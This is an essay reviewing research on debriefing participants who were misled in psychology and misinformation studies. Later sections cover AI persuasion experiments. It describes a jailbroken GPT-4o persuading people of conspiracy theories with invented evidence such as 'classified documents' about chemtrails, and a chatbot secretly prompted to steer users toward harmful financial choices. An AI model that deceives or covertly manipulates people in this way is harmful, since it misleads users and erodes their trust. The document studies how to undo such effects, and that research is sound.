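McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007) questioned whether any of these mechanisms was needed to explain the original result. The standard outcome debriefing told people that their score was false, but not that the test was false too. A student could therefore still believe that she had a real score she hadn't been told, and that it measured something about her. If she tried to guess it, the invented score was the only number she had to start from. Psychologists call such a starting point an anchor, because people tend not to move far enough away from it.

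McFarland and colleagues therefore wrote a "revised outcome debriefing" telling participants that the feedback was false and that the social perceptiveness test wasn't a real test. It removed the effects of the feedback better than the standard version, which suggests that at least part of the belief perseverance psychologists found in 1975 came from an incomplete debriefing. The anchoring part of their account is less certain. People rely on anchors more when distracted, so the counting task should have made the false feedback persist more, but it made the feedback persist less.

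Their objection applies less to the firefighter result. In the study with the table above, the debriefing told participants that both cases were entirely fictitious, so it left out nothing about the evidence. But it also said that the researchers didn't know whether risk-taking helps firefighters. That question has a true answer, and a participant who wanted one had only the answer she had just worked out, whereas a student who learns that a test is bogus has no true score to wonder about. This difference may explain both sets of findings. If so, a debriefing works best when it gives people the right answer or shows them that there isn't one, though none of these experiments tested this directly.

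### A stronger debriefing against a stronger experience

Miketta and Friese (2024), in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, tested the revised debriefing on an experience more painful than a low score for judging notes. Students (85 in one study, 92 in the other) played Cyberball, an online game in which they tossed a ball with what they thought were two other people but were actually scripted players. Some students got the ball a third of the time, while others got it twice at the start and never again. The game took about four minutes.

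Students read a thorough debriefing, which explained that the other players and their universities didn't exist, that the computer had been following a script, and that chance had decided who would be left out. Before continuing, students had to confirm they understood that they had not actually been excluded, or that they had not been playing with anyone. Half rated their mood before reading the debriefing and half afterwards.

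In the two studies combined, students excluded during the game had weaker positive feelings than the others by 0.65 standard deviations and stronger negative feelings by 0.77. After the debriefing the differences were 0.65 and 0.67, so mood clearly hadn't returned to normal. The debriefing may have helped a bit, since excluded students who had read it felt better than those who hadn't by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the samples were too small to rule out no effect.

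In the larger study, 52 students answered a follow-up questionnaire, half of them within about 11 hours. The excluded students reported thinking about the game more and feeling worse about it, averaging 2.03 against 1.61 on a five-point scale. Miketta and Friese say the after-effects lasted more than a day, but they rely on an average delay of 42 hours, which some very late replies pulled up, so several hours is a safer estimate. Miketta's dissertation found the same kind of failure in experiments that gave people false, hurtful feedback about themselves, where neither written nor spoken debriefings restored participants' well-being.

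The Cyberball result probably has little to do with beliefs, though. Earlier research found that being left out hurts about as much when people know in advance that they are playing against a computer. The students really did spend four minutes watching a ball go past them, and if no false belief was causing the hurt, correcting one wouldn't help. For AI experiments, the result is more relevant to relieving distress than to correcting beliefs. Someone frightened or belittled by a chatbot may still be upset after accepting that everything it told her was invented.

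### What carries over to AI text

The explanation theory applies best to deceptive AI text, because a persuasive chatbot mostly supplies reasons, and people seem to keep believing those reasons after the evidence is discredited. If a model invents a leaked document and then explains why a government would want to hide it, a debriefing that exposes the document as fake does not refute the supposed motive.

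Davies's finding makes the prediction less gloomy, because participants in AI experiments mostly read the model's reasons, and reasons people have only read seem to fade more easily than ones they thought of themselves. A conversation falls somewhere in between, since the participant contributes to it. Any task that has participants put the case in their own words before the correction, as writing a mock social media post might, is closer to the written explanations that made the firefighter theory so persistent.

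McFarland and colleagues' point also applies to chatbots. Telling a participant that some of a chatbot's claims were false is like telling a student that her score was wrong. The participant may still think that the chatbot reached its position by looking at the evidence. She also needs to know that the researchers chose that position for it, so its confidence is not evidence of which side is right.

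A process debriefing, which explains how beliefs outlast their evidence, is practical because every participant can receive the same explanation, even when no two conversations were alike. Ross and colleagues showed that it helped people revise their views of themselves. Randomised comparisons of debriefing formats can test whether it also helps people revise their views of a claim about vaccines or elections.

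The old experiments are a poor guide to the size of the problem for other reasons too. Their participants had no other source for the belief in question, which was about a talent they had never tested or a correlation someone had made up. People usually come to a conspiracy theory or a policy question with opinions and some knowledge, which could make a false belief easier or harder to dislodge. Researchers can also tell people what really produces the trails behind aircraft, whereas researchers in the firefighter experiment had no true answer to give in the debriefing. Telling people the truth should help with checkable facts, but it won't help much with the policy questions in Google DeepMind's study, where a participant who has moved towards one side can't look up the correct answer.

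The samples were also small. With ten people in a group, a study can detect only a large residual effect, so a debriefing that leaves a modest effect can appear to have removed it entirely. AI experiments with hundreds or thousands of participants could detect a residual effect of a few points.

Both Ross and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues took their ratings within minutes of the debriefing, when participants still remembered it well. Those ratings can't show whether a belief that survived would have faded by the following week, or whether one that seemed to have gone would come back once participants forgot the debriefing.

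## Follow-up studies days and months after a debriefing

Researchers have to contact participants again to find out whether a corrected belief stays corrected, and few do. Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020), in *Fool Me Twice*, followed up Irish voters six months after showing them invented stories about the country's 2018 abortion referendum. In *Debriefing works*, Ciara Greene and Gillian Murphy followed up readers of invented COVID-19 news after a week. Greenspan and Loftus retested students five to eight days after misleading them about a video of a theft. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, followed up people three days after trying to convince them they had once got lost in a shopping centre. Murphy and Greene worked on all three Irish studies, so the evidence comes from a small group of researchers.

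| Study | Delay | What the debriefing told people | Comparison | Who came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | Six months | Which stories the researchers had invented | 474 new recruits who had never seen the stories | 630 people who had signed up for a year of surveys |
| *Debriefing works* | One week | Which stories the researchers had invented, with true information on each topic | The same people's earlier answers, and invented stories new to them | 1,738 of 4,228, of whom 1,547 were analysed |
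| Greenspan and Loftus, study 1 | About five days | That the study contained misinformation, and why | Students whom nobody had misled or debriefed | 389 of 402, of whom 373 were analysed |
| Greenspan and Loftus, study 2 | About eight days | Nothing, the same general statement, or a longer one naming one of two false details | Undebriefed students, and students whom nobody had misled | 448 of 529, of whom 439 were analysed |
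| Greene, Ryan and colleagues | Three days | That the researchers had made up the event, and how false memories form | The same people's earlier answers | 101 of 123 |

If participants believe a false claim less at follow-up than they did in the first session, the cause may be forgetting or a general wariness of the researchers rather than the debriefing. Comparing participants with an unexposed control group shows whether the study has left them worse off. To isolate the effect of the debriefing, researchers also need a group that they misled but did not debrief.

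Dropout matters most for the COVID-19 study, where almost half the participants left no valid email address. If the people who felt tricked were the ones who dropped out, the results look better than they should.

### Belief fell after the first session

The shopping-centre study repeated a famous experiment from 1995. A relative, usually the mother, told the researchers about real events from the participant's childhood. The researchers mixed three of these with an invented one, in which the participant got lost in a shop at age five. They then interviewed the participant twice about all four. By the end, 14% of the 123 participants said they remembered getting lost, and another 52% believed it had happened.

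The interviewer then explained over the video call that one of the four events was false and let participants guess which. Participants learned that the researchers, not their mothers, had made it up, and why. Belief in the event fell to 7% immediately and was 8% three days later. Memory of it fell more slowly, from 14% to 11% and then to 6%. At the follow-up, only two people both remembered the event and believed it had happened, and they seemed to be thinking of another occasion that may have been real.

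This is a large fall, but it is hard to say how far the figure should have fallen. Some children do get lost in shops, so the right level isn't zero, and nobody questioned a comparison group who had never heard the invented story. The starting figures may also overstate how much there was to undo. At the follow-up, 17% of participants said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer, and for them the debriefing may only have removed the need to be polite.

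The researchers had coded the interviews themselves and found a false memory rate of 35%. Brewin and colleagues later reanalysed the transcripts and found that people judged to have a false memory explicitly recalled fewer than two of six core details on average, according to Tombs in *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*. Greene and colleagues sensibly measured the debriefing's effect using participants' own reports.

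Stronger suggestions seem to have larger lasting effects. Greene and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Oeberst and colleagues in which interviewers pressed some participants hard to recall invented childhood events, and 56% formed a false memory. A session on how memories can be false cut this to 23%. A year later, after a full debriefing, about a quarter still accepted or remembered the events.

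In the COVID-19 study, each participant read two of four invented stories. One story linked the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app to Cambridge Analytica, a firm notorious for misusing personal data. The debriefing showed participants their two stories again with a correction for each, such as that there was "no known association" between the app and the firm. It also explained how easily false memories form.

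A week later, the average truth rating of the debunked stories had fallen from 29 to 19 on a scale from 0 to 100. But participants rated the other two invented stories, which they were seeing for the first time, at only 22. So roughly seven of the ten points may reflect a general suspicion of anything this research team showed them. Debunking a particular story lowered its rating by only about three points more, though seeing the story twice may have raised its rating and hidden part of the effect.

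By contrast, participants were more likely to "remember" a story from the first session than a new one (7% against 2% for a story about a dangerous vaccine), even after Greene and Murphy had discarded answers that named the study as the source. Some people apparently remembered the story but forgot where it came from. This looks less worrying because participants who had read the vaccine story and then been debriefed were as willing to be vaccinated as those who had not yet seen it. However, the stories had barely changed people's intentions in the first place, so the debriefing had little to reverse.

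After a second debriefing at the end of the follow-up, about 22% of participants still believed the contact-tracing story, compared with 5% to 7% for each of the other three stories. Nobody measured how many people already suspected the app of mishandling their data, so the 22% includes an unknown number who would have believed something similar anyway.

### Debriefed people against people never exposed

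Murphy and colleagues included the comparison that the COVID-19 study lacked. In the week before the referendum, participants read two invented stories among four true ones. One invented story reported that a campaign had been forced to destroy illegal posters funded by foreign lobby groups, and the researchers randomly chose whether it named the Yes or the No campaign. In the debriefing, the researchers showed participants the invented stories again, labeled FALSE, and told them that the stories "should in no way be taken into account when deciding how to vote".

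Six months later, 14% of the debriefed participants said they remembered the poster story, down from 24% before the debriefing. Among new recruits seeing the story for the first time, 21% said they remembered it. The debriefed participants were therefore less likely to accept the story than people new to it.

Returning participants were also less likely to "remember" an invented story about Facebook that neither group had seen before (9% against 16%). The gap was seven points for both this story and the poster story, which suggests that returning participants had learned to distrust the survey more than they had learned anything about posters. This distrust may also have led them to doubt true stories, since fewer of them remembered a true report that the Pope had criticised the referendum result (15% against 25%).

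When Murphy and colleagues then told everyone that some of the stories might be fake, 66% of the returning participants and 62% of the new recruits picked out the poster story, a difference that could be due to chance. If the effect of the original correction had lasted, the returning group should have done much better. Among those who explained their choice, only 5% mentioned the earlier survey. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that people may have forgotten the study after six months.

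Even so, participants who had read a particular true story in May were much more likely to remember it in November than those who had read its counterpart about the other campaign (70% against 44%). Repetition produced no such increase for the invented poster story (13% against 15%), perhaps because the debriefing had cancelled the effect. This evidence is weak because the two versions of the poster story differed only in which campaign was at fault, so reading one could have made the other familiar too.

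The protection was also narrow. People who saw the same version of the poster story twice were equally likely to remember it whether or not it suited their politics. Among those who saw the opposite version at the follow-up, 23% remembered it if it embarrassed the other side, compared with 8% if it embarrassed their own. Correcting one claim may do little to protect people against the opposite claim, which is a problem for debriefings about chatbots that can make the same point in many ways.

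Unlike Murphy and colleagues, Greenspan and Loftus found that misinformation still affected people after a debriefing. Their students watched a 45-second video and then answered questions, some of which included false details: that a woman's grey jacket was red, and that a thief who took a wallet had taken a camera. A research assistant read out a debriefing that used the kind of wording ethics boards recommend. About five days later, misled students still gave the false answers significantly more often than students who had not been misled, although the gap had narrowed. Among students who had first given a false answer, 75% repeated it for the jacket and 63% for the camera.

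These two percentages overstate the residual effect, since some students would have picked the false answer from the three options even if they had not been misled. They also cannot be used to judge whether the debriefing helped, because everyone who was misled was also debriefed.

### What the debriefing itself did

Greenspan and Loftus fixed this in their second study by randomly assigning 439 students to be misled or not, and to get no debriefing, the typical debriefing or a longer one. The longer version explained how memory errors arise and why they matter in court, reassured students that such errors are normal, and named one of the two false details, the camera, but not the other, the jacket.

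The table shows what share of the students who gave the false answer in the first session gave it again about eight days later.

| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Longer debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera (named in the longer debriefing) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Red jacket (never named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

The typical debriefing had almost no effect, probably because it didn't tell students which details were false. The longer debriefing explained how memory goes wrong, but it left misled students no better off on the jacket detail. It worked well enough on the camera detail that they no longer differed significantly from the other students.

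The 18% comes from fewer than 30 people, so the true figure could easily be twice as high. Greenspan and Loftus also never tested a short debriefing that named the camera, so naming it may work only with the surrounding explanation, though the explanation alone clearly wasn't enough.

Students rated each of the two debriefings 4.4 out of 5 for how well it explained what had really happened in the experiment.

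### What research on other corrections adds

Psychologists have studied corrections of news stories, health myths and rumours far more often than debriefings. Meta-analyses of the correction studies seem at first to contradict each other. According to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues found that misinformation persisted strongly after debunking, and more so when the debunking was more detailed. This may be because researchers write longer rebuttals for more elaborate falsehoods.

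*A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) pooled 205 effect sizes from 74 reports, with 60,861 participants, and concluded that attempts to correct false claims about science were on average unsuccessful. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, and its confidence interval included zero.

Simmons, on the statistics blog Data Colada, objected that this average combines two opposite measures. Some correction studies compare corrected people with people who are still misled, which measures how much the correction achieved. Others compare corrected people with people who were never misled, which measures how much of the misleading effect remains. Simmons likens averaging the two to saying that a diet did nothing because a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds has lost five and has five still to lose.

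In the earlier invented example, a correction removes ten points of an induced shift and leaves four. Entering these in a meta-analysis as +10 and −4 gives an average of 3, which is neither the amount removed nor the amount left.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, also dispute the null result. Chan and Albarracín say in their published reply (2025) that they combined studies of belief updating, perseverance, debunking, correction and continued influence to judge how well debunking works, which is the procedure Simmons objects to. Hu, Lu and Yang, in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the analysis and got the same main results, but this shows only that the arithmetic was right. Simmons's objection is the stronger argument, and the null result shouldn't count as evidence that debriefings fail.

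The American Psychological Association's 2025 consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them, and works best when it explains in detail why the claim is wrong. *Strategies to correct vaccine misinformation on social media for pregnant women* (2025) cites a recent meta-analysis in which messages that refuted a scientific misconception did better than messages that didn't.

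### Corrected beliefs drift back

In *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) asked students in one experiment and older adults in a second to rate a mix of myths and true statements. Participants then learned which statements were true and rated them all again, either immediately or after a delay of up to three weeks.

Some explanations were a single sentence, such as that listening to Mozart won't raise a child's IQ. Others also gave the reason, noting that a popular book had misrepresented the research and that the original study neither tested infants nor measured IQ. The detailed explanations changed beliefs for longer. Over one week, belief in the corrected myths rose again by more than belief in the confirmed facts fell, particularly among older adults, but this difference didn't appear over three weeks.

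Swire and colleagues attribute the drift to memory. A person who learns that the Mozart claim is false stores it with something like a "not true" label. Recalling the label takes effort and gets harder with time, while the claim still feels familiar. For a true statement, familiarity and recollection lead to the same answer, so it matters less if one fails.

*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* reports an experiment with about 600 people in which the effects of misinformation and its correction both faded, but the effect of the correction faded more. Setting aside variation due to other factors, the correction accounted for 49% of the variation in how much people relied on the misinformation when they answered straight away, and 7% when they answered after a delay. The misinformation's own share fell from 43% to 15%. A debriefing can therefore seem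 to correct people fully on the day but leave them partly misled later, because they forget it faster than they forget the false story.

There is little evidence that belief in a false claim rises above its original level after a correction. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* traces the only clear demonstration of such a backfire to an unpublished manuscript about a flu-vaccine leaflet. So researchers needn't be afraid to repeat a false claim to refute it.

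Murphy and colleagues found that participants had not drifted back toward believing the stories after six months, possibly because the stories were invented. Nobody outside the study was repeating the poster story, so nothing reminded participants of it once they forgot it. Real myths also circulate outside the study, so someone debriefed about chemtrails can see the theory again online the same evening, when the rebuttal has already started to fade.

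### How much the differences explain

Greene and Murphy conclude that researchers who debrief carefully can study sensitive topics "secure in the knowledge" that they have met their ethical obligations. The best evidence for this is that Irish voters were no more likely to accept a planted story six months later than people who had not taken part in the study, and that few people went on believing in a planted childhood event. The evidence against it is that some students went on seeing a red jacket, and that vaccine hesitancy among Clayton and colleagues' participants was still 8.4 points above the control group's after a standard debriefing, down from 14.3.

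Differences in how specific the debriefings were explain a good part of this disagreement. All three Irish studies told people exactly which item was false, while the typical debriefing in the theft study did not. In Greenspan and Loftus's study, which used the same students and the same video, debriefing succeeded or failed depending on whether it named the false detail, so differences in topic or population can't explain the contrast.

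Topic probably explains some of the rest. Under one debriefing procedure, three times as many people kept believing the contact-tracing story as the one about coffee. The contact-tracing story was plausible and touched on a worry many people already had. A 2018 meta-analysis by Walter and Murphy (a different Murphy) is consistent with this. According to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, the meta-analysis suggests that debunking may be 60% less effective for real-world misinformation than for misinformation made up by researchers.

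Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. False memories are the hardest effect to remove and perhaps the least important. *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (Clark, Nash and colleagues, 2012) used doctored video to convince people that they had performed actions they hadn't. Debriefing weakened the belief, but people kept something like a memory of the actions. People mostly act on what they believe, so a study that counts such memories as failures makes debriefing look less effective than it is.

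Belief in a single event is also much easier to correct than an attitude such as vaccine hesitancy, which doesn't depend on any one story. Persuasive chatbots mostly target such attitudes, so Clayton and colleagues' result is a better guide to them than the poster story or the shopping centre.

None of the follow-up studies gave a detailed debriefing on a real, contested claim and also included both a group that was not debriefed and a group that was never shown the false material. Greene and Murphy considered leaving some participants undebriefed but decided against it because they were unwilling to send people home with false beliefs about COVID-19 during the pandemic. They suggest that future studies delay the debriefing for a comparison group. This would be easier to defend when the false claim is harmless, but debriefings already correct harmless claims most easily.

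## Randomised comparisons of debriefing formats

Clayton and colleagues measured the effect of a debriefing while still debriefing everyone who saw false material before they left. They randomly assigned these participants to answer questions about their beliefs either before or after the debriefing. Answers given before it show the effect of the misinformation, and answers given after it show how much of that effect remained. A third group read only placebo content. The whole experiment took place in one short session, so it can't show what people believed the following week.

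### Asking before or after the debriefing

In spring 2022, Clayton and colleagues used this design with 1,827 Americans to repeat two published experiments, one on misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines and the other on claims of voter fraud. They used the standard debriefing that university ethics boards require.

Before the debriefing, vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher than in the placebo group. Afterwards it was 8.4 points higher, so the debriefing seems to have removed about 40% of the induced shift.

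That 5.9-point difference was not statistically significant. Its standard error, which shows how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the study with new people, was 3.6 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about −1 to 13 points. At −1, the debriefing would have made people slightly more hesitant, and at 13 it would have undone nearly all of the misinformation's effect. The study could not distinguish between these possibilities, so it did not show that the debriefing had no effect. If a debriefing does remove 5.9 points, a study of this size would detect the effect only a little more than a third of the time. Researchers would need about three times as many participants for an 80% chance of detecting it.

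The evidence for the residual effect is stronger. The estimate was 8.4 points with a standard error of 2.9, which gives a plausible range of about 3 to 14 points. The data support the claim that people were still more hesitant after a standard debriefing than they would otherwise have been, but they don't show that the debriefing was useless.

The election experiment is less informative because the voter-fraud claims didn't shift beliefs in the sample as a whole and so left the debriefing nothing to undo. Among Republicans, who already trusted elections less, debriefings failed in several versions of the analysis. This fits the idea that debriefings work less well on claims people were already inclined to believe, though results from a subgroup are less reliable.

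Clayton and colleagues then ran the same design with 1,739 people and non-political myths, including the one about toilets. The standard debriefing worked more consistently in this study, and every estimate was in the direction of more accurate beliefs. They attribute the difference to few people having strong prior beliefs about such things. That is probably right, but the two studies also recruited from different online platforms and ran a few months apart, and neither randomly assigned participants to a political topic or a non-political one.

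### A fact-check and an "I affirm" button

Clayton and colleagues first tried to improve the standard debriefing by giving it earlier. Most online studies debrief people on the last page, perhaps after several unrelated tasks. In autumn 2022, the researchers instead debriefed participants immediately after the belief questions. This worked for Democrats but not for the sample as a whole.

Researchers tested a fuller format in 2023, first with 2,789 people and then with 1,983 on another platform. Straight after the belief questions, participants read an extensive fact-check of the false material. They then had to click a button labelled "I affirm" beneath a statement that they knew they had been "exposed to false information for the purpose of this research". A second sentence corrected the particular claim, so people who had read that COVID-19 came from a Chinese laboratory were told that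 there was no evidence the virus was created in one.

In both studies this format made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. Clayton and colleagues put the effect at 1.25 standard deviations, so the average person who received the new format ended up more accurate than roughly nine in ten people who did not. Corrections rarely have effects this large. The average effect in the disputed meta-analysis of science corrections was 0.11.

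This effect is suspiciously large, and the affirmation may have inflated it. Participants who have just confirmed that there is no evidence for the laboratory story know which answer the researchers want. When asked a moment later how likely the story is, they may give that answer out of politeness or to avoid contradicting themselves. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people changed their beliefs sincerely or for how long, and they suggest following participants over time. The effects of corrections tend to fade within weeks, so even sincere changes might have shrunk.

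Some of the gain probably came from correcting beliefs that people held before the experiment. Many Americans had heard the laboratory story long before 2023, and a good fact-check would change some of their minds. Clayton and colleagues say that their format leaves people better informed than they would otherwise have been. That is a benefit if the fact-check is right, but it makes the two points a poor measure of how much planted belief the debriefing removed.

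The wording of an affirmation also matters when the facts are unsettled. In 2023 scientists and governments still disagreed about whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. An escape is different from deliberate creation, but a participant could easily miss the distinction and leave believing she had agreed that no laboratory was involved. Researchers should be at least as sure of a sentence they make people affirm as of one in a published paper.

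### Which part does the work

The new format combines early timing, a fact-check and an affirmation. Clayton and colleagues point out that one or two of these might be enough, but the 2023 studies did not test them separately. A full test would need eight groups, one for each combination, which is affordable online when the effect is this large.

The autumn 2022 study suggests that early timing isn't enough on its own. The case for the fact-check is better, because corrections of the particular falsehood have also worked in other researchers' experiments. In Greenspan and Loftus's study of the theft video, naming the camera greatly reduced the number of students who still gave the false answer eight days later. That result also weakens the politeness objection, since students who only want to please are less likely to remember the desired answer after a week. But people don't have political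 feelings about whether a thief took a camera or a wallet, so the result may not apply to political falsehoods.

*Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs* reports a preregistered experiment with 896 Americans, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. The experiment is closer to the case Clayton and colleagues studied, and there too the fact-checks were what reduced false beliefs. As with the vaccine result, this doesn't prove that the standard debriefing did nothing. With three formats, there were probably about 300 people in each group, too few to detect a small effect reliably.

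The second experiment in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* analysed about 620 people. Some participants got a warning beforehand that discredited the source, some got a specific rebuttal afterwards, and some got both. The rebuttal significantly reduced people's reliance on the misinformation, with or without the warning. The warning alone did not significantly reduce it, though the evidence that it had no effect was weak. Researchers often hope that a line in the consent form saying that a chatbot may be wrong will partly replace debriefing, but this experiment gives them little reason to rely on it.

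The fact-check probably accounts for most of the debriefing's effect. Nobody has shown that the affirmation adds anything, but it takes only a few seconds, so researchers correcting a false claim about a settled fact lose little by including it. Costello and colleagues included one in their chatbot experiments.

### Trust and scepticism afterwards

Unlike an ordinary fact-check, a debriefing tells readers that the people correcting them also misled them on purpose. The experiment with 896 Americans tested whether this admission makes people more distrustful, but both debriefings improved participants' view of the study. Perhaps people already suspect that something is going on and are glad to have it explained.

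Students in the second study by Greenspan and Loftus reacted in a similar way. When asked whether they had learned a lot from taking part, they averaged 3.0 out of 5 with no debriefing, 3.5 with the typical one and 4.0 with the longer one. Debriefing did not significantly change their willingness to recommend the study to a friend. These scores are a reason to write a fuller debriefing, but they are a poor guide to accuracy, because students also liked the typical debriefing, which barely corrected them.

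Doubt about true information is a more serious side effect. Belief in true news fell slightly after the standard debriefing, as one would expect when people are told that some of what they read was false but not which part. A careful reader would then trust all of it a little less. A specific debriefing should prevent this by identifying the false parts, though perhaps not entirely. The Irish voters who doubted the true story about the Pope had learned exactly which stories were invented, though they may have differed from the new recruits in other ways.

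This doubt matters more if it spreads beyond the study. A participant who becomes wary of the next item in the same survey is being sensible, since the researchers have just admitted to tricking her. It would be worse if she also doubted the next day's newspaper. Neither study can separate these two reactions, because the researchers who tricked the participants also asked all the questions.

Naming the falsehood can also make people more confident about what is true. Greenspan and Loftus asked students to rate their confidence in each answer. Among those who got the longer debriefing, confidence about what the thief stole rose from 3.28 to 3.77 out of 5 between the two sessions. It rose even among students who had never given the false answer. Confidence about the jacket, which the debriefing didn't mention, fell in the misled students whichever debriefing they got. Greenspan and Loftus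 had interpreted a similar fall in their first study as a sign that the debriefing had partly worked, but their second study, which included misled students who got no debriefing, makes that interpretation doubtful.

In AI experiments, participants' trust in AI systems is also a concern. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. For about half, the interface flagged the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Afterwards the researchers told everyone that they had prompted the chatbot to manipulate them, and revealed its hidden aim.

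Participants rated the chatbot's advice immediately before and after this disclosure. The ratings fell in both groups, and the disclosure probably caused this fall in advice ratings. On three of the five questions, ratings fell more among people who had not seen the flags, which makes sense because the disclosure was news to them.

General trust in AI assistants also fell. Participants became less likely to agree that assistants give competent advice, are honest about their aims, have users' best interests in mind, or can be relied on without double-checking. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the manipulative chatbot. But they measured general trust only at the start of the study and after the disclosure, so the conversation and the disclosure could each have caused the fall. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to ask some participants between the conversation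 and the disclosure.

Some of this lost trust may do people good, since it is sensible to check a chatbot's advice before acting on it. The conclusion that AI assistants in general give poor advice is harder to justify, because the participant met one that researchers had instructed to behave badly. A debriefing could tell her that the chatbot followed special instructions that ordinary assistants do not have. The researchers did not test whether that would help, and such a debriefing might reassure people too much, because commercial chatbots can also have hidden incentives.

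### Whether anyone reads it

All of this assumes that participants read the debriefing. In the laboratory, a research assistant can read it aloud. Online, Greenspan and Loftus spread the text over several pages and made students stay on each page for several seconds. Students who got the longer text said they had paid as much attention as the others, but people are poor judges of their own attention and have a reason to overstate it. An "I affirm" button makes participants stop, but they can click it without reading the text.

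Clayton and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks before the experiment started. This is normal practice and gives cleaner results, but it means the two-point gain was measured among people who were paying attention. Researchers have a duty to everyone they mislead, including people who were distracted.

Far fewer people read a debriefing that arrives after the session. McCambridge, Kypri and Wilson (2012), in *How Should Debriefing Be Undertaken in Web-Based Studies?*, tested this on 11,943 students at four New Zealand universities. The students had taken part in what looked like research on drinking. Some believed they were only answering surveys, while others believed they were in the treatment or control group of an alcohol education trial. Everyone received the same material, and the researchers were studying whether people drink differently, or report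 their drinking differently, depending on the kind of study they think they are in.

In September 2011 the researchers emailed all the participants. Half, chosen at random, got the explanation in the email itself, with links to the results and the study protocol, the detailed plan of the research. The other half got a link to a web page with the explanation and the same two links.

| | Explanation in the email | Explanation behind a link |
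|---|---|---|
| Students | 6,051 | 5,892 |
| Opened the page with the explanation | Not applicable | 24.2% |
| Opened the results | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| Opened the protocol | 3.3% | 6.1% |
| Median time on the results page | 25.0 seconds | 25.3 seconds |

Putting the explanation behind a link instead of in the email roughly doubled the share of students who went on to the results, and McCambridge and colleagues suggest using a link when researchers want people to read further. But three quarters of the students sent a link never saw even the basic explanation, and McCambridge and colleagues say they might prefer to put the text in the email if later studies found equally low rates. The researchers couldn't tell from the email program how many students in the other group read the explanation, so the trial doesn't show which method informed more people.

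The choice of format is easier for a study that plants a false belief. Participants need to read the correction, and only a few will want the protocol, so a link that most people ignore is a bad place for the correction.

More than 24% of people might read a debriefing email after an AI experiment. The students' email arrived months after many of them had taken part, had a dull subject line and gave no hint of deception. A message that began "the chatbot you talked to yesterday gave you false information about vaccines" would surely attract more readers. But failing to reach people mattered less in the alcohol study, because it left them with no false belief about the world.

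The ethics committee and the universities received no complaints from the students. McCambridge and colleagues had worried that the debriefing might itself upset people by revealing a deception they hadn't noticed, but they found no sign of this. However, students who never opened the explanation had no reason to complain, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that students didn't mind. McCambridge and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Fisher and Fyrberg in which about 70% of students took a largely utilitarian view of such deception, while about 30% might be offended by it.

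## AI experiments that measured people again after the debriefing

Clayton and colleagues could write their fact-check in advance, but chatbot conversations differ too much for that. Costello and colleagues had a second chatbot write each participant's correction on the spot, then asked participants for a third rating. In another 2026 study, chatbots secretly promoted certain books, and participants could reconsider their choice after learning about the promotion.

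### A second chatbot corrects the first

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers analysed only people who began between 25 and 75 on the scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory, depending on random assignment. Everyone whose chatbot had argued for it went through the same debriefing:

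1. A written page disclosed that the chatbot might have given false or misleading information, and that the study was about AI persuasion.
2. Participants affirmed that they understood this.
3. They talked to a second chatbot, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted the false claims in it.
4. They rated the theory a third time, on the same scale.

The researchers also showed the second chatbot the instructions they had given the first. They told it to acknowledge the participant's experience without judging her, to correct each false claim with verifiable facts "in as much detail as possible", and to give her some critical thinking tools for the future. Its opening message had to cover all the false claims. Participants could send up to ten messages but could leave after one, so some probably got little more than that first rebuttal.

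Study 1 used a "jailbroken" GPT-4o, which the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to comply with almost any request. Study 2 used the ordinary version. The table shows how average belief changed.

| Change in belief (points on a 0–100 scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After the chatbot argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| From then until after the debriefing | −19.2 | −15.4 |
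| From start to finish | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| For comparison: people whose chatbot argued against the theory | about −12 | about −13 |

The first two rows don't add up exactly to the third because adjusted and raw averages differ slightly. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, reported smaller falls after the debriefing (17.7 and 14.6 points) but the same end points, which matter most.

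In both studies, the debriefing removed the whole induced shift and lowered belief further. The standard debriefing that Clayton and colleagues tested on vaccine misinformation removed about 40% of the shift.

The chemtrails participant, whose rating rose from 49 to 99 and then fell to 10, moved much further than the average. The first chatbot told this person about "classified documents" and about laboratories finding barium, aluminium and strontium in air samples, and then about health problems and damage to ecosystems. The participant's replies went from mild concern to a call for everyone to stand up and help bring about change. Such a large reversal within one session is encouraging, but the averages don't show how often such reversals happened. In Study 1, the chatbot raised belief by 40 points or more in 8% of the people it argued with, and these people need the correction most.

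### What the third rating leaves open

Participants gave the third rating minutes after reading the rebuttal, and the paper mentions no follow-up. The effects of other corrections have faded within weeks, sometimes faster than the effects of the misinformation they corrected.

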